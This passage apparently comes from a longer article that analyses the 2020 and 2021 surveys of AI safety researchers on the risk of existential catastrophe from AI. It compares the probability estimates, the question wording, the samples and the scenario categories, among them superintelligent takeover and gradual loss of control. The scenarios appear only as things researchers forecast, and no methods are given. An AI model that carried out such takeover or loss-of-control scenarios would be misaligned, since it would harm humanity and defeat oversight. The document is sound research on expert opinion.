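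"Other" had the highest median, at 20%, but it covers any number of scenarios, none of which need be as likely as "Superintelligence". The figure does suggest that many researchers thought the published scenarios left out much of the danger. Clarke and colleagues saw this, along with the researchers' disagreement and low confidence, as a reason to work out more scenarios in detail. They conceded that people had tried and failed to settle some of these disputes, which could mean that progress is hard, but they thought the effort so far had been small.

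### How likely was a catastrophe in the first place?

Clarke and colleagues left the overall level of risk out of their published summary. It became public because Bensinger had just published his own survey and readers were puzzled by how high its numbers were. Clarke joined the discussion a few days before the August 2020 results appeared, and gave the following estimates for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI:

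| Condition | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| No further AI safety or governance work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality | 32% | 25% |

(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. "Rationality" here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.)

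The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe near or above 50%, while at least half put it at 10% or less. According to Alexander, individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

The mean and median estimates for the next 50 years are each about half the all-time figure, so respondents placed much of the danger after 2070. People who now expect very capable AI within a few years would consider that a long way off.

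The third row is close to the question that AI Impacts asked Shah in 2019, when his answer left about 10% for extinction. The August 2020 median was much higher, at 25%, but it also includes wars, misuse and catastrophes that people survive. If about half of it comes from misaligned AI, as the median respondent's answers to the scenario questions suggest, that leaves around 12%. This comparison is crude because it multiplies two medians and because Shah's answer left out gradual loss of control. Still, Shah's optimism may have been less unusual than AI Impacts' way of choosing interviewees suggests.

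The first and third rows show that respondents expected further work by these communities to reduce the risk, from a mean estimate of 32% to 23%. Many respondents were doing that work themselves or belonged to these communities, so they had a reason to think well of it.

Some people may also have felt pressure in the other direction, toward lower numbers. In the comments on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, one respondent to the August 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, for fear that high numbers would make the community look weird. This respondent gave the high numbers anyway and had guessed correctly about the colleagues, as the median was 10%. Nobody knows whether others in the same position lowered their answers.

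### Moving away from "Superintelligence"

69% of respondents said that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance.

Clarke and colleagues pointed out that respondents might still find a fast takeoff as plausible as before, but now think that some other catastrophe would probably happen first. The results therefore don't necessarily show that most of the field had stopped believing in a sudden takeover by a single AI, though such a shift would fit with what the optimists told AI Impacts in 2019.

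The original scenario may also have lost support simply because researchers had more scenarios to choose from. Almost all of the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and somebody who joined the field before that had only one well-known scenario to consider. If that person later divided the probability of catastrophe among five or six scenarios, the original would get a smaller share even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

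The 69% also measures only the direction of change, so a respondent who went from 90% to 10% counts the same as one who went from 15% to 12%. Respondents were also relying on memory. Most of the change presumably happened before GPT-3, but Clarke and colleagues didn't publish any dates. The median for "Superintelligence" was still in the same narrow range as those of the four rival scenarios.

Alexander concluded from the survey that concerns had "diversified a lot over the past few years" and that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong. The second conclusion is better supported because it relies on respondents' views at the time rather than their memories of earlier views. He was surprised that war and misuse hadn't ranked above the other scenarios. He reasoned that even if the more futuristic scenarios were correct, people might destroy themselves with AI before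 anyone built the systems those scenarios describe.

He also concluded that even people who work on aligning AI mostly put the probability of human extinction from unaligned AI at only about 10%. But the survey's 10% covered every kind of existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars between humans and futures in which humanity survives, and many respondents worked on governance. Taken literally, this means their estimate for extinction from unaligned AI should have been lower than 10%.

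### Overlapping scenarios and a very broad definition

Several respondents complained that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. Clarke and colleagues had tried to separate some of them, for instance by excluding from Part 1 any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurred. But Christiano thought the breakdown in Part 2 would probably come during a crisis, such as a conflict between states, and might be hard to tell apart from the conflict itself. If a war started, the automated systems failed, and humanity never regained control, respondents could reasonably classify the outcome as either War or Part 2.

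Clarke agreed with the complaint. Before launching the survey, the team had tested drafts in about ten sessions, each with someone thinking aloud while filling one in. More than once, they changed whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive to satisfy one tester, and the next tester asked them to change it back. Clarke came to think that more careful wording would not have solved the problem, because the field didn't yet have categories that nearly everyone could accept. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from respondents picturing different events when they read the same description.

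Another objection concerned the survey's broad definition of an AI catastrophe as one that different decisions about AI could have prevented. A reader pointed out that this technically includes disasters caused by too little AI. For example, if nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroys civilisation, the war counts as an AI catastrophe as long as an aligned AGI would have prevented it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases.

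The survey team replied that they had meant to include them and should have said so. They guessed that most respondents never thought of the possibility, so the omission probably hadn't distorted the results much. A critic objected that the two kinds of disaster call for opposite remedies, since one is a reason to stop AI research and the other is a reason to fund it. The team answered that they had only wanted to learn what people thought would go wrong, not what anyone should do about it. This is a fair defence of the scenario results, but a weak one of the 10% and 23% figures, which combine whatever each respondent decided to count. Clarke suspected that some respondents had made the opposite mistake and read "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction alone.

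In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riche, tried to derive research priorities from the scenario probabilities. He calculated that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw such conclusions, because the respondents were so uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields of research don't correspond neatly to scenarios. For example, certain kinds of better cooperation would make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riche answered that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort across several problems. That may be right, but it doesn't support the ratio he had calculated.

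The team also wanted to learn which arguments had led people to work on AI safety and governance. They sorted the arguments into "general" and "specific" ones, but some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction, and the answers were too unclear to use. None of the three had run a survey like this before, and they had not decided in advance how to analyse the results. Clarke said afterwards that they should have asked more open-ended questions and seriously considered interviews, where a researcher can check that both people mean the same thing. Interviewing a good share of the researchers might have taken less time, since there were so few to reach.

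## How much risk did researchers report in May 2021?

The May 2021 survey came out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about what AI safety researchers believed. On 28 April 2021, Joe Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned, power-seeking AI at about 5% in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy. He split the argument for worrying into six steps and gave each one a probability.

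Two days later Bensinger objected that 5% was far too low, and he suspected that splitting the argument into stages had led to an underestimate. Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can easily give a small number. If each of six steps looks 60% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.6^6, or just under 5%. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, replied that good forecasters often break a question down like this, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. Carlsmith treated the 5% as tentative and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

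Bensinger also thought the figure was out of line with what specialists believed, and repeated a prediction from September 2017. The prediction was that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% that the future will permanently lose a drastic amount of its value because researchers fail to solve one or more technical safety problems.

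Carlsmith had consulted some of these specialists and had a different impression of those outside MIRI. Shah, one of the optimists AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, offered to bet against the prediction. By the next day he and Bensinger were emailing about it, and on 3 May Bensinger began sending out a survey.

### Two questions and ten thousand researchers

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons:

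1. Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research.
2. AI systems don't do, or don't optimise for, what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

Bensinger used a thought experiment to define "enough" in the first question. Somebody invents a way to run human minds on computers well before anyone builds AGI. Ten thousand top researchers, well managed and well coordinated, then work together on technical AI safety for what feels to them like 200 years. Nothing else about the world changes. The question is how likely it is that our actual future will be drastically worse than the future of that world.

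The first question is about how much good a huge research effort would do. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible could be almost certain of catastrophe and still give a very low answer, because the ten thousand researchers would fail too. That person should give a high answer to the second question, which covers misaligned AI whether or not research could have prevented it. Bensinger originally planned to ask only the first question, and added something like the second after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested it.

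Bensinger explained the survey in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, a post published a few days before the results, and some readers found the first question strange. One pointed out that better world governance could also prevent a catastrophe, so it would be odd to blame the catastrophe on a lack of research. Another said that the note with the thought experiment had completely changed their interpretation of the question. A third expected the ten thousand researchers to soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical, and to start doing moral philosophy and political science under another name.

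At least one respondent used a different standard. This person, from MIRI, answered 50% while imagining that alignment research went "much better" than in reality, rather than that the whole of civilisation made an ideal effort.

### Who received it

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger also asked a representative at each of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to forward the survey to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work before. The original plan was to survey only technical safety researchers, but Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting.

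The survey ran from 3 to 26 May, though some people didn't receive it until the 17th. About 117 people received it, and 44 (38%) answered. The number of recipients is approximate. CHAI's representative gave a figure from memory, and FHI's representative passed the survey to a deliberately broad group. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted it in a chat channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many members fitted it.

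Bensinger published the answers in an anonymised spreadsheet and left the analysis to others. One of the 44 respondents gave ranges (10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second) because their probabilities kept shifting and they felt "something pathological" happened when they tried to answer. The figures below cover the other 43.

| | Too little safety research | AI doesn't do what its deployers intended |
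|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest answers | 1.9% and 98% | 2% and 98% |
| People who answered 10% or less | 16 | 9 |
| People who answered 50% or more | 11 | 18 |

The medians describe few of the respondents well. On the first question, more people gave answers of 10% or below than answers between 15% and 49%, and a quarter of respondents answered 50% or more. People who answer 2% and 98% can both think that AI safety deserves their career, but they expect very different futures. The respondent who gave 1.9% and 2% put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94%, and said their low answers didn't come from doubt about the technology. They also said that they took even a 2% risk quite seriously.

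Shah summarised the survey in his newsletter and called its numbers "ridiculously non-robust". He asked readers not to cite the survey as evidence that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

### MIRI and everyone else

Respondents could state their affiliation, and 27 did.

| Affiliation | People | Mean, question 1 | Mean, question 2 | Range, question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 26–98% |
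| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 10% and 68% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 8–50% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 5–25% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2–25% |
| None given | 17 | 33% | 45% | 3–92% |

MIRI's respondents were much more pessimistic than the others. The 22 people who named an organisation other than MIRI averaged 19% on the first question and 28% on the second. On the first question, the lowest answer from the five MIRI respondents (26%) was above the highest from the six at OpenAI (25%).

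Some respondents outside MIRI were also pessimistic. One of the two CHAI respondents answered 68% and 63%, and two people at FHI answered about 50% to both questions. MIRI's five respondents disagreed with one another, answering 26%, 50%, 80%, 96% and 98% to the first question. Without them, the survey's means for the two questions would fall to 25% and 35%.

Nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation, but some DeepMind and MIRI researchers may be among the 17 respondents who left the field blank. These 17 were more worried than the non-MIRI respondents who named an employer, so the averages for the organisations could be misleading if the most pessimistic people were the least willing to say where they worked.

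Bensinger also asked what kind of work people had done. Twenty-six had done a lot of technical safety research but not a lot of governance or strategy work. Ten had done the reverse, two had done a lot of both and six had done a lot of neither. The technical researchers averaged 34% and 42% on the two questions, with medians of 22.5% and 35%. The strategy researchers averaged 19% and 32%, with medians of 12% and 16.5%.

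MIRI accounts for part of this difference, because all five of its respondents had done technical work and none counted as a pure strategy researcher. Even without them, the technical group's mean on the first question is 28% and its median 20%. The strategy group's mean would be only 12% without one researcher who answered 80%. So technical researchers seem to have been more worried about misaligned AI. This fits the slight tendency Alexander noticed in the August 2020 results for people to worry most about the risks they work on.

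### Why some people gave two very different answers

Most respondents answered the two questions similarly, with 25 of the 43 giving answers within five percentage points of each other. Some explained why. One person, who answered 25% and 30%, argued that a civilisation willing to hold everything up for a research project of that size would have to be willing to give up a lot of competitive advantage, and that this willingness alone would remove most of the danger.

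But 12 people put the second risk at least 20 points above the first. The usual explanation was that somebody has to apply the research. One of them, who answered 20% and 90%, thought doing enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 20% and 50%, cared a lot about work on how AI gets deployed and read the first question as excluding it.

A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% gave three ways AI could go wrong no matter how much research was done. Whoever builds the decisive system might implement an alignment solution badly or ignore it. Alignment might always make AI less capable, so that competition pushes developers to skip it. The alignment problem might also have no solution.

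An OpenAI researcher answered 15% and 30% and said that the gap depended on when the research happens. They thought the prospects would be fairly good if ten thousand researchers spent 200 years building the first AGI themselves and thinking carefully about safety as they went. If the researchers instead spent 200 years writing a blueprint and handed it to somebody else, the builders might not follow it. The respondent had assumed a blueprint, and said their two answers would otherwise have been about the same.

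These comments matter when using the survey to measure confidence in technical research. A low answer to the first question could come from someone who expects AI to go well, or from someone who expects it to go badly and doubts that more research would help.

Other gaps came from a broad reading of the second question. One strategy researcher at FHI answered 10% and 50%, partly because an excellent future might require advanced AI that does what people want. If nobody ever builds such AI, the future falls short and AI has failed to do what people wanted, though only trivially. Under the narrow reading this person considered most plausible, their second answer would be about 15%. A respondent at Open Philanthropy who answered 15% and 50% included the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy. An AI could then only shape people's preferences into something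 arbitrary and satisfy those.

Respondents also questioned the words "wanted/intended". A researcher at FHI pointed out that the people deploying an AI may have bad intentions, in which case the world could benefit if the system disobeyed. This researcher answered 56%, assuming Bensinger meant AI doing things that are bad for the future, but would have answered 38% under a literal reading. A respondent at MIRI wondered whether the phrase referred to people's current values or the values they would hold after reflection.

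Five people gave a higher number for the first question than for the second. Those answers can be consistent, because an effort on the scale of the thought experiment might also solve problems that have nothing to do with misaligned AI. One respondent, who answered 10% and 5%, thought the researchers might find technical ways to prevent failures of cooperation between people, possibly including nuclear war. Humanity would then lose those benefits by not doing the research, even if every AI system did what its owners intended.

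### How much is "drastically less"?

Bensinger didn't say how much value the future had to lose to count. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the phrase confusing because it could describe either a wonderful future, far better than the present, that could have been drastically better still, or one in which somebody destroys the world. This respondent tried to compromise between the two readings, and would have given a higher number for the first and a lower one for the second.

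A reader raised a related problem after the results came out. If the future could contain an astronomical amount of value, losing a thousandth of it would be an enormous loss in absolute terms, even though the future would still be 99.9% as good as it could have been. Bensinger had meant a large relative loss, so this case wouldn't count. But Bensinger did think that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would be an existential catastrophe.

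Other commenters found this threshold surprisingly low. One quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who leaves the exact threshold vague but says that in an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Bensinger checked Bostrom's writing and concluded that Bostrom's view was closer to Ord's. The survey hadn't mentioned the 10% threshold, so respondents probably had something closer to Ord's definition in mind.

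Bensinger had left the phrase vague so that people wouldn't get stuck on the threshold. If failure with AGI almost always means losing at least 98% of the future's value, it hardly matters whether "drastic" begins at 50% or 80%. This argument is reasonable for respondents who expect failure to mean extinction, but weaker for those who had mediocre futures in mind, evidently including the respondent who split the difference. Bensinger conceded that a number would have been useful, and one reader suggested asking instead what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost.

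### Rough answers, some of them old

Many respondents warned that their estimates were unstable. One at CHAI had spent about three minutes on the question, though they had thought about related issues for many days. Another had estimated to the nearest three percentage points, but said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of points. An FHI researcher who answered 20% and 40% asked people not to take those figures seriously at all.

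At least some of the answers from May 2021 were opinions that people had formed by about the time GPT-3 appeared. A technical researcher at OpenAI, who had worked in the field for about six years, answered 10% and 30% by recalling estimates they had been pondering for a long time. These hadn't moved significantly in about two years, since well before GPT-3. The respondent who answered 10% and 5% said that the 5% was anchored on things they had said "a year or two ago", and that perhaps they should update it. Bensinger didn't ask when people had last changed their minds, so the number of such answers is unknown.

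### The 2017 prediction

To test the prediction, Bensinger counted the technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations. Eleven of the 19 (58%) put the first risk above 10%, as did 10 of the 15 who did technical research (67%). Both figures are well short of 80%. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger attributed this partly to changes in the field since 2017, but admitted that it also cast doubt on the original claim. Shah had believed that the claim was false in 2017 as well, though with less confidence.

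Five of the 11 researchers who answered above 10% worked at MIRI. Only six of the 14 researchers at FHI, CHAI and OpenAI answered above 10%, so Carlsmith's impression of the people outside MIRI was more accurate than Bensinger's.

However, the result depends heavily on the words "above 10%". Of the eight people whose answers were not above 10%, five had answered exactly 10%, a popular round number. If Bensinger had predicted "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 people (84%) would have fit his prediction.

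The choice of question also matters. Bensinger considered the first question reasonably close to the 2017 claim, but the two differ if alignment is impossible. The research community would then fail to solve the problem, which fits the claim, but a bigger effort wouldn't have helped. On the second question, 15 of the 19 researchers (79%) answered above 10%. This doesn't confirm the prediction, because the second question is broader than the 2017 claim and includes cases where researchers find a solution but developers don't use it. It does show that most of these researchers saw a substantial risk from misaligned AI, and that some of them didn't attribute it to a shortage of research.

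### What outsiders expected

Bensinger had invited readers to predict the results before seeing them. Six people's forecasts for the whole survey appear below, with the predicted mean first and the median second.

| Forecaster | Question 1: mean, median | Question 2: mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 23%, 15% | 33%, 25% |
| William Kiely | 18%, 10% | 45%, 30% |
| Ben Pace | 15%, 15% | 17%, 17% |
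| "bsokolowsky" | 69%, 64% | 40%, 37% |
| Michael Aird | 14%, 6% | No forecast |
| Sam Clarke | Median only: 5% | Median only: 5% |
| **Actual result** | **30%, 20%** | **40%, 30%** |

Five of the six people expected lower answers to the first question than Bensinger received. Clarke, who had helped run the August 2020 survey, made the predictions furthest below the actual medians.

In the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, another reader predicted the average for each organisation, and every prediction was too low. The closest was for OpenAI on the first question, where the reader predicted 11% and the actual average was 13%. For Open Philanthropy, the reader predicted 8% on the second question, but the four respondents there averaged 35%. The reader attributed the errors to their own relative optimism.

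Aird had started a public collection of such estimates, *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), a year earlier. Aird correctly expected MIRI's respondents to be far more worried than the rest, but guessed that they would average 40% on the first question and everybody else 7%. The new results were about the fourth highest compared with the roughly 15 estimates already in the database. Aird found this hard to explain, because many of the earlier estimates had come from people at the same organisations.

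## Why did two surveys of similar people give such different levels of risk?

In August 2020, researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. That question covered wars between humans and deliberate misuse as well as AI systems with the wrong goals. Nine months later, Bensinger asked only about AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them wanted. This narrower question should have produced lower estimates, but the median was 30% and the mean was 40%.

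The real difference is probably wider than the gap between these figures. The median respondent in August attributed about half of the total risk to misaligned AI, so the August figure for misaligned AI alone would be very roughly 5%, a sixth of the May median.

Shortly after Bensinger's results appeared, he and Clarke publicly compared their surveys. To explain the gap, they looked at who had answered and how the questions were asked. Neither attributed it to researchers becoming more worried between the surveys. That can't be ruled out, because nobody asked the same people the same question twice. But GPT-3 came out before both surveys, and at least two of the May respondents were repeating estimates they had held for a year or more.

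### MIRI's share of the answers

MIRI's researchers were far more pessimistic than anyone else in May 2021, and they made up more of the sample. Of the 27 people who named an employer in May, 5 worked at MIRI (19%). In August it was 1 of 43 (2%). On Bensinger's second question, the five MIRI respondents averaged 80% and the other 22 averaged 27.8%. The average for all 27 was therefore:

(5 × 80 + 22 × 27.8) / 27 ≈ 37%

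If MIRI staff had made up the same share as in August, it would have been:

(1 × 80 + 42 × 27.8) / 43 ≈ 29%

The August mean was 23%, so this adjustment removes more than half of the difference between the means. The remaining gap of six points is small for samples of this size. If one of the 22 people outside MIRI had answered 90% instead of 10%, their average would have risen by almost four points. However, the August figure still includes war and misuse, so the gap would be larger than six points if both surveys covered the same risks.

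The calculation also leaves out respondents who didn't name an employer, 17 in May and 32 in August, and either group could include more MIRI staff. Bensinger checked whether MIRI staff had been unusually likely to reply, and reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* that they made up about 15% of the people who received the survey, not far below their 19% share of respondents who named an employer.

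The answers from MIRI staff explain much less of the gap between the medians, because a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot but barely move a median. Among people who named an employer other than MIRI, the median on the second question was 26%, according to Bensinger's comment under *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, which is still far above 10%.

On the first question, about too little safety research, the median outside MIRI was exactly 10%. That answer need not match the one from the August survey, since someone who thinks research would achieve little can answer low and still expect disaster. But Clarke and colleagues had defined an AI catastrophe as one that humanity could have avoided by acting differently, so some respondents may have been answering something closer to Bensinger's first question than to his second.

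### Different lists of people

MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy received both surveys. Bensinger's survey also went to OpenAI, DeepMind and people who had recently left OpenAI. Clarke and colleagues also sent theirs to policy institutes, smaller groups and independent researchers. Bensinger had expected these differences to matter more than MIRI's presence.

Including OpenAI in the May survey can't explain its higher numbers, because OpenAI's six respondents were the least worried group. The 16 people who named FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy averaged about 30% on the second question, so OpenAI's answers slightly narrowed the gap between the surveys.

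The mix of jobs is a more plausible explanation. In May, respondents who did only strategy or governance work had a median of 16.5% on the second question, compared with 35% for those who did only technical work. Clarke and colleagues had invited several organisations that mainly do policy. If most of their respondents resembled Bensinger's strategy and governance respondents, much of the gap between the medians would disappear. But only ten people in the May survey were in that group, and even their mean (32%) was higher than that of the August respondents.

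The two teams also sought slightly different kinds of people. Clarke and colleagues wanted researchers who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. Bensinger guessed that Clarke's August sample therefore had more people who had spent a day on a careful estimate but mostly worked on something else, such as biosecurity. He guessed that his own May sample had more alignment researchers who hadn't thought much about forecasting.

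One respondent to the August survey suspected that its wider audience knew less about the subject and so relied more on what they took to be the expert consensus. If experts understate the risk in public, people who copy the consensus will also give estimates that are too low. The respondent admitted to defending an earlier hunch, and nobody has tested this explanation.

### What people took the questions to mean

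Clarke and colleagues asked about an "existential catastrophe", while Bensinger asked about the future's value being "drastically less than it could have been". Clarke thought the two phrases meant nearly the same thing and would have given the same estimate for either. But Clarke thought Bensinger's phrase sounded more likely, and that some respondents to Clarke's August survey might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction.

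Such a misreading could matter a lot. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports that, in February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10%, but thought there was a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power. Someone with those views could have given a low answer in August 2020 and a high one in May 2021 without changing their mind.

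Readers of the May survey spent longer arguing about Bensinger's 10% threshold for how much of the future's value has to be lost to count. Bensinger found it odd to say that losing 40% didn't count, and suggested "hyperastronomical catastrophe" as a name for any loss of 5% or more. Another reader preferred to call the middling losses "trajectory changes".

This dispute probably explains little of the gap between the surveys. Bensinger hadn't told respondents about the 10% threshold. The August definition was also just as vague, since it included futures in which humanity falls "permanently and drastically short" of its potential. The threshold could have raised the May numbers only if many people expected a moderate loss and counted it in May but not in August.

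Some respondents to the May survey read the second question more broadly than it was worded in other ways. Two at FHI also gave the lower figures they would have chosen on a narrower or more literal reading. Using those figures would reduce the average for respondents outside MIRI from 27.8% to about 25%. Others may have read the question just as broadly without leaving a comment.

A narrower question also got higher answers in a much larger survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who each received one of three questions about extinction. Those asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median of 5%. Those asked how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI gave a median of 10%, even though the first question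 covers every case the second does. An outcome may seem more likely when the question describes how it would happen. Bensinger's second question described a cause, unlike the August question about the overall risk.

### A list of numbers, or an empty box

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to choose from 33 probabilities between 0.0001% and 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger asked respondents to write in a number.

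Bensinger argued that offering so many low options makes low answers seem normal. The list also started with the lowest numbers, and on Bensinger's screen it took three pages of scrolling to reach 65%, though Bensinger doubted that the order mattered much. Anyone who aimed for the middle of the list would have chosen 20%, which is above the August median, so the list can't fully explain the low answers.

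The format of a question can greatly change the answers of people who haven't thought about the subject before. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, it also surveyed college graduates. Asking them for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of the probability of extinction by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that the format had probably influenced the tournament's experts less, because most of them already had views. The same should apply to AI safety researchers. Still, a researcher who thinks the risk is "somewhere between 5% and 40%" has to choose one number, and the options on the screen may influence that choice.

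### Who was asking

Bensinger worked at MIRI and had been arguing about the size of the risk on a public forum days before sending the survey. Bensinger acknowledged that the argument might have anchored respondents who had followed it, or that they might have given higher answers because they knew Bensinger was worried. Clarke thought this probably explained part of the difference between the surveys.

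Anyone who had read that exchange knew what Bensinger believed. Bensinger told Carlsmith that being 95% sure of avoiding disaster by 2070 was "an awful lot of confidence", and accused effective altruists of habitually understating the danger in public. One example was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which in 2017 had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at 1–10%. Carlsmith replied that giving high numbers for the sake of caution was also a mistake.

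But the debate centred on Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which could have anchored people in the other direction. Bensinger's public prediction also failed because so many researchers answered exactly 10% instead of more, and people eager to please him would be unlikely to choose that number. This suggests that the effect was small, at least on the first question.

The May survey was also much shorter, and Bensinger thought it might have attracted people who were busier, lazier or less interested in the subject. It isn't obvious whether such people would give higher or lower estimates of risk. The longer survey had the better response rate, at 56% compared with 38%. A long survey doesn't necessarily lose people halfway through. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered at least one question in its 2023 survey reached the last page, though that figure leaves out anyone who looked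 at the survey and decided not to start.

Clarke also mentioned random noise as a possible cause. At least half of the August respondents gave 10% or less, compared with only 9 of 43 on the second question in May. If the two groups had been random samples of people with the same views, answering the same question, a difference this large would occur less than one time in a hundred, even after removing the five people who said they worked at MIRI. Chance can explain the last few points between the means, but it poorly explains the gap between the medians. That gap most likely came from the different mix of jobs and a second question that people read broadly. The August list of options may also have contributed. Measuring the effect of each would require giving both versions of the question to the same group of people.

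### Higher than most public estimates too

The May numbers were also high compared with the estimates that individual researchers had published. Aird (2020) had collected these in a database, and a later copy, *xrisk questions*, added several more. They include:

| Who | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| James Fodor, a critic of Ord's estimates | 0.05% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years, by one route |
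| Ben Garfinkel, FHI | 0.1–1% | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks | 5% (median) | Human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI |
| Machine-learning researchers in a survey published in 2017 | 5% (median) | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI |
| Shah | About 5%, possibly raised to 9% in 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI working against people |
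| Ord | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
| Christiano | About 10% | Share of the future's value lost by failing to align AI |
| Stuart Armstrong, FHI | 33–50% in 2014, 5–30% in 2020 | Humanity not surviving AI (2014); existential risk from AI (2020) |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | 33–50% | Existential catastrophe this century, perhaps from AI alone |
| Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher | 50% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |

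Aird warned that few of the estimates describe exactly the same thing, and that they are unlikely to be independent because many of the people who gave them had talked to one another or seen each other's numbers. Some estimates also changed over time. Armstrong said in 2014 that his number "fluctuates a lot", and his 2020 range was well below his earlier estimate.

Several of the estimates have a deadline, while Bensinger's questions had none. In the August survey, the median estimate was 5% for the next 50 years and 10% for all time. The 5% matches Carlsmith's estimate for the period up to 2070, although the August question covered more kinds of catastrophe. A deadline could therefore leave out a large part of the risk that people had in mind. But Aird knew that some people in the database didn't think transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive before their deadline, and for them a deadline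 would make less difference.

Bensinger thought that people with high estimates were less willing to publish them, because a researcher who calls a risk likely sounds like a crank predicting doomsday, while one who calls it unlikely but worth attention sounds sober and scientific. He thought similar pressures had led scientists to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020. Pessimists might also keep quiet for fear of starting a panic, which could push developers into a race or governments into bad regulation. One researcher had noticed that in two conversations they gave lower probabilities than usual of advanced AI arriving soon, because the other person seemed likely to be put off by high ones.

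Aird agreed that such pressure was plausible, but pointed out that it should make anonymous surveys give higher estimates than public ones in general. Three earlier anonymous surveys, in 2008, 2017 and August 2020, had all given lower estimates than Bensinger's. Another reader answered that 2008 was too long ago to count and that the machine-learning researchers in the 2017 survey reasoned very differently from people in effective altruism. The August 2020 survey is the hardest to dismiss, because it went to some of the same organisations as Bensinger's less than a year earlier. Its median of 10% was no higher than Ord's public estimate.

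Chance could also have affected which estimates became public. Very few people had published one, and Bensinger suggested that if the first few happened to be optimistic, other optimists might have felt freer to speak and pessimists less so. He also thought that people who trust society to handle AI well tend to trust it to discuss AI sensibly, which would make optimists more willing to publish.

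Aird remained confused but leaned towards thinking that something about the May survey had attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers. Aird also suggested that noise, reluctance to publish high numbers and Bensinger's influence on respondents had each widened the gap slightly. Several small causes would fit the comparison with the August survey. MIRI's larger share of respondents in May added about eight points to that survey's mean, and two people's broad readings of the question added another two.

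## Did any survey ask which research directions looked promising?

No known poll from 2019 to 2021 asked alignment researchers to rank research agendas. The closest substitute is a November 2020 table in which one researcher, Andrew Critch, scored ten research areas.

A poll on promising research directions may still exist in an old forum thread. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Expert Survey* that the few earlier expert surveys covered governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety, and that none compared technical research topics. But they left out a survey of alignment researchers that AE Studio, an organisation interested in neglected approaches to alignment, published on a forum in 2024. Their statement is therefore weak evidence that nobody ran a small forum poll in 2020.

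Clarke and colleagues deliberately left research directions out of the August 2020 survey. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, they said that somebody could run another survey about interventions, and that an "other recent survey" had already done so. They almost certainly meant Bensinger's, because the online copy of *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* lists a comment from 14 June 2021 on the August survey among the pages that link to it.

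Bensinger asked about only one intervention, more technical safety research of any kind. The thought experiment gave ten thousand researchers 200 years but didn't specify what they would work on. A theorist who imagined them proving theorems about idealised agents and an engineer who imagined them training neural networks could both have answered 20%.

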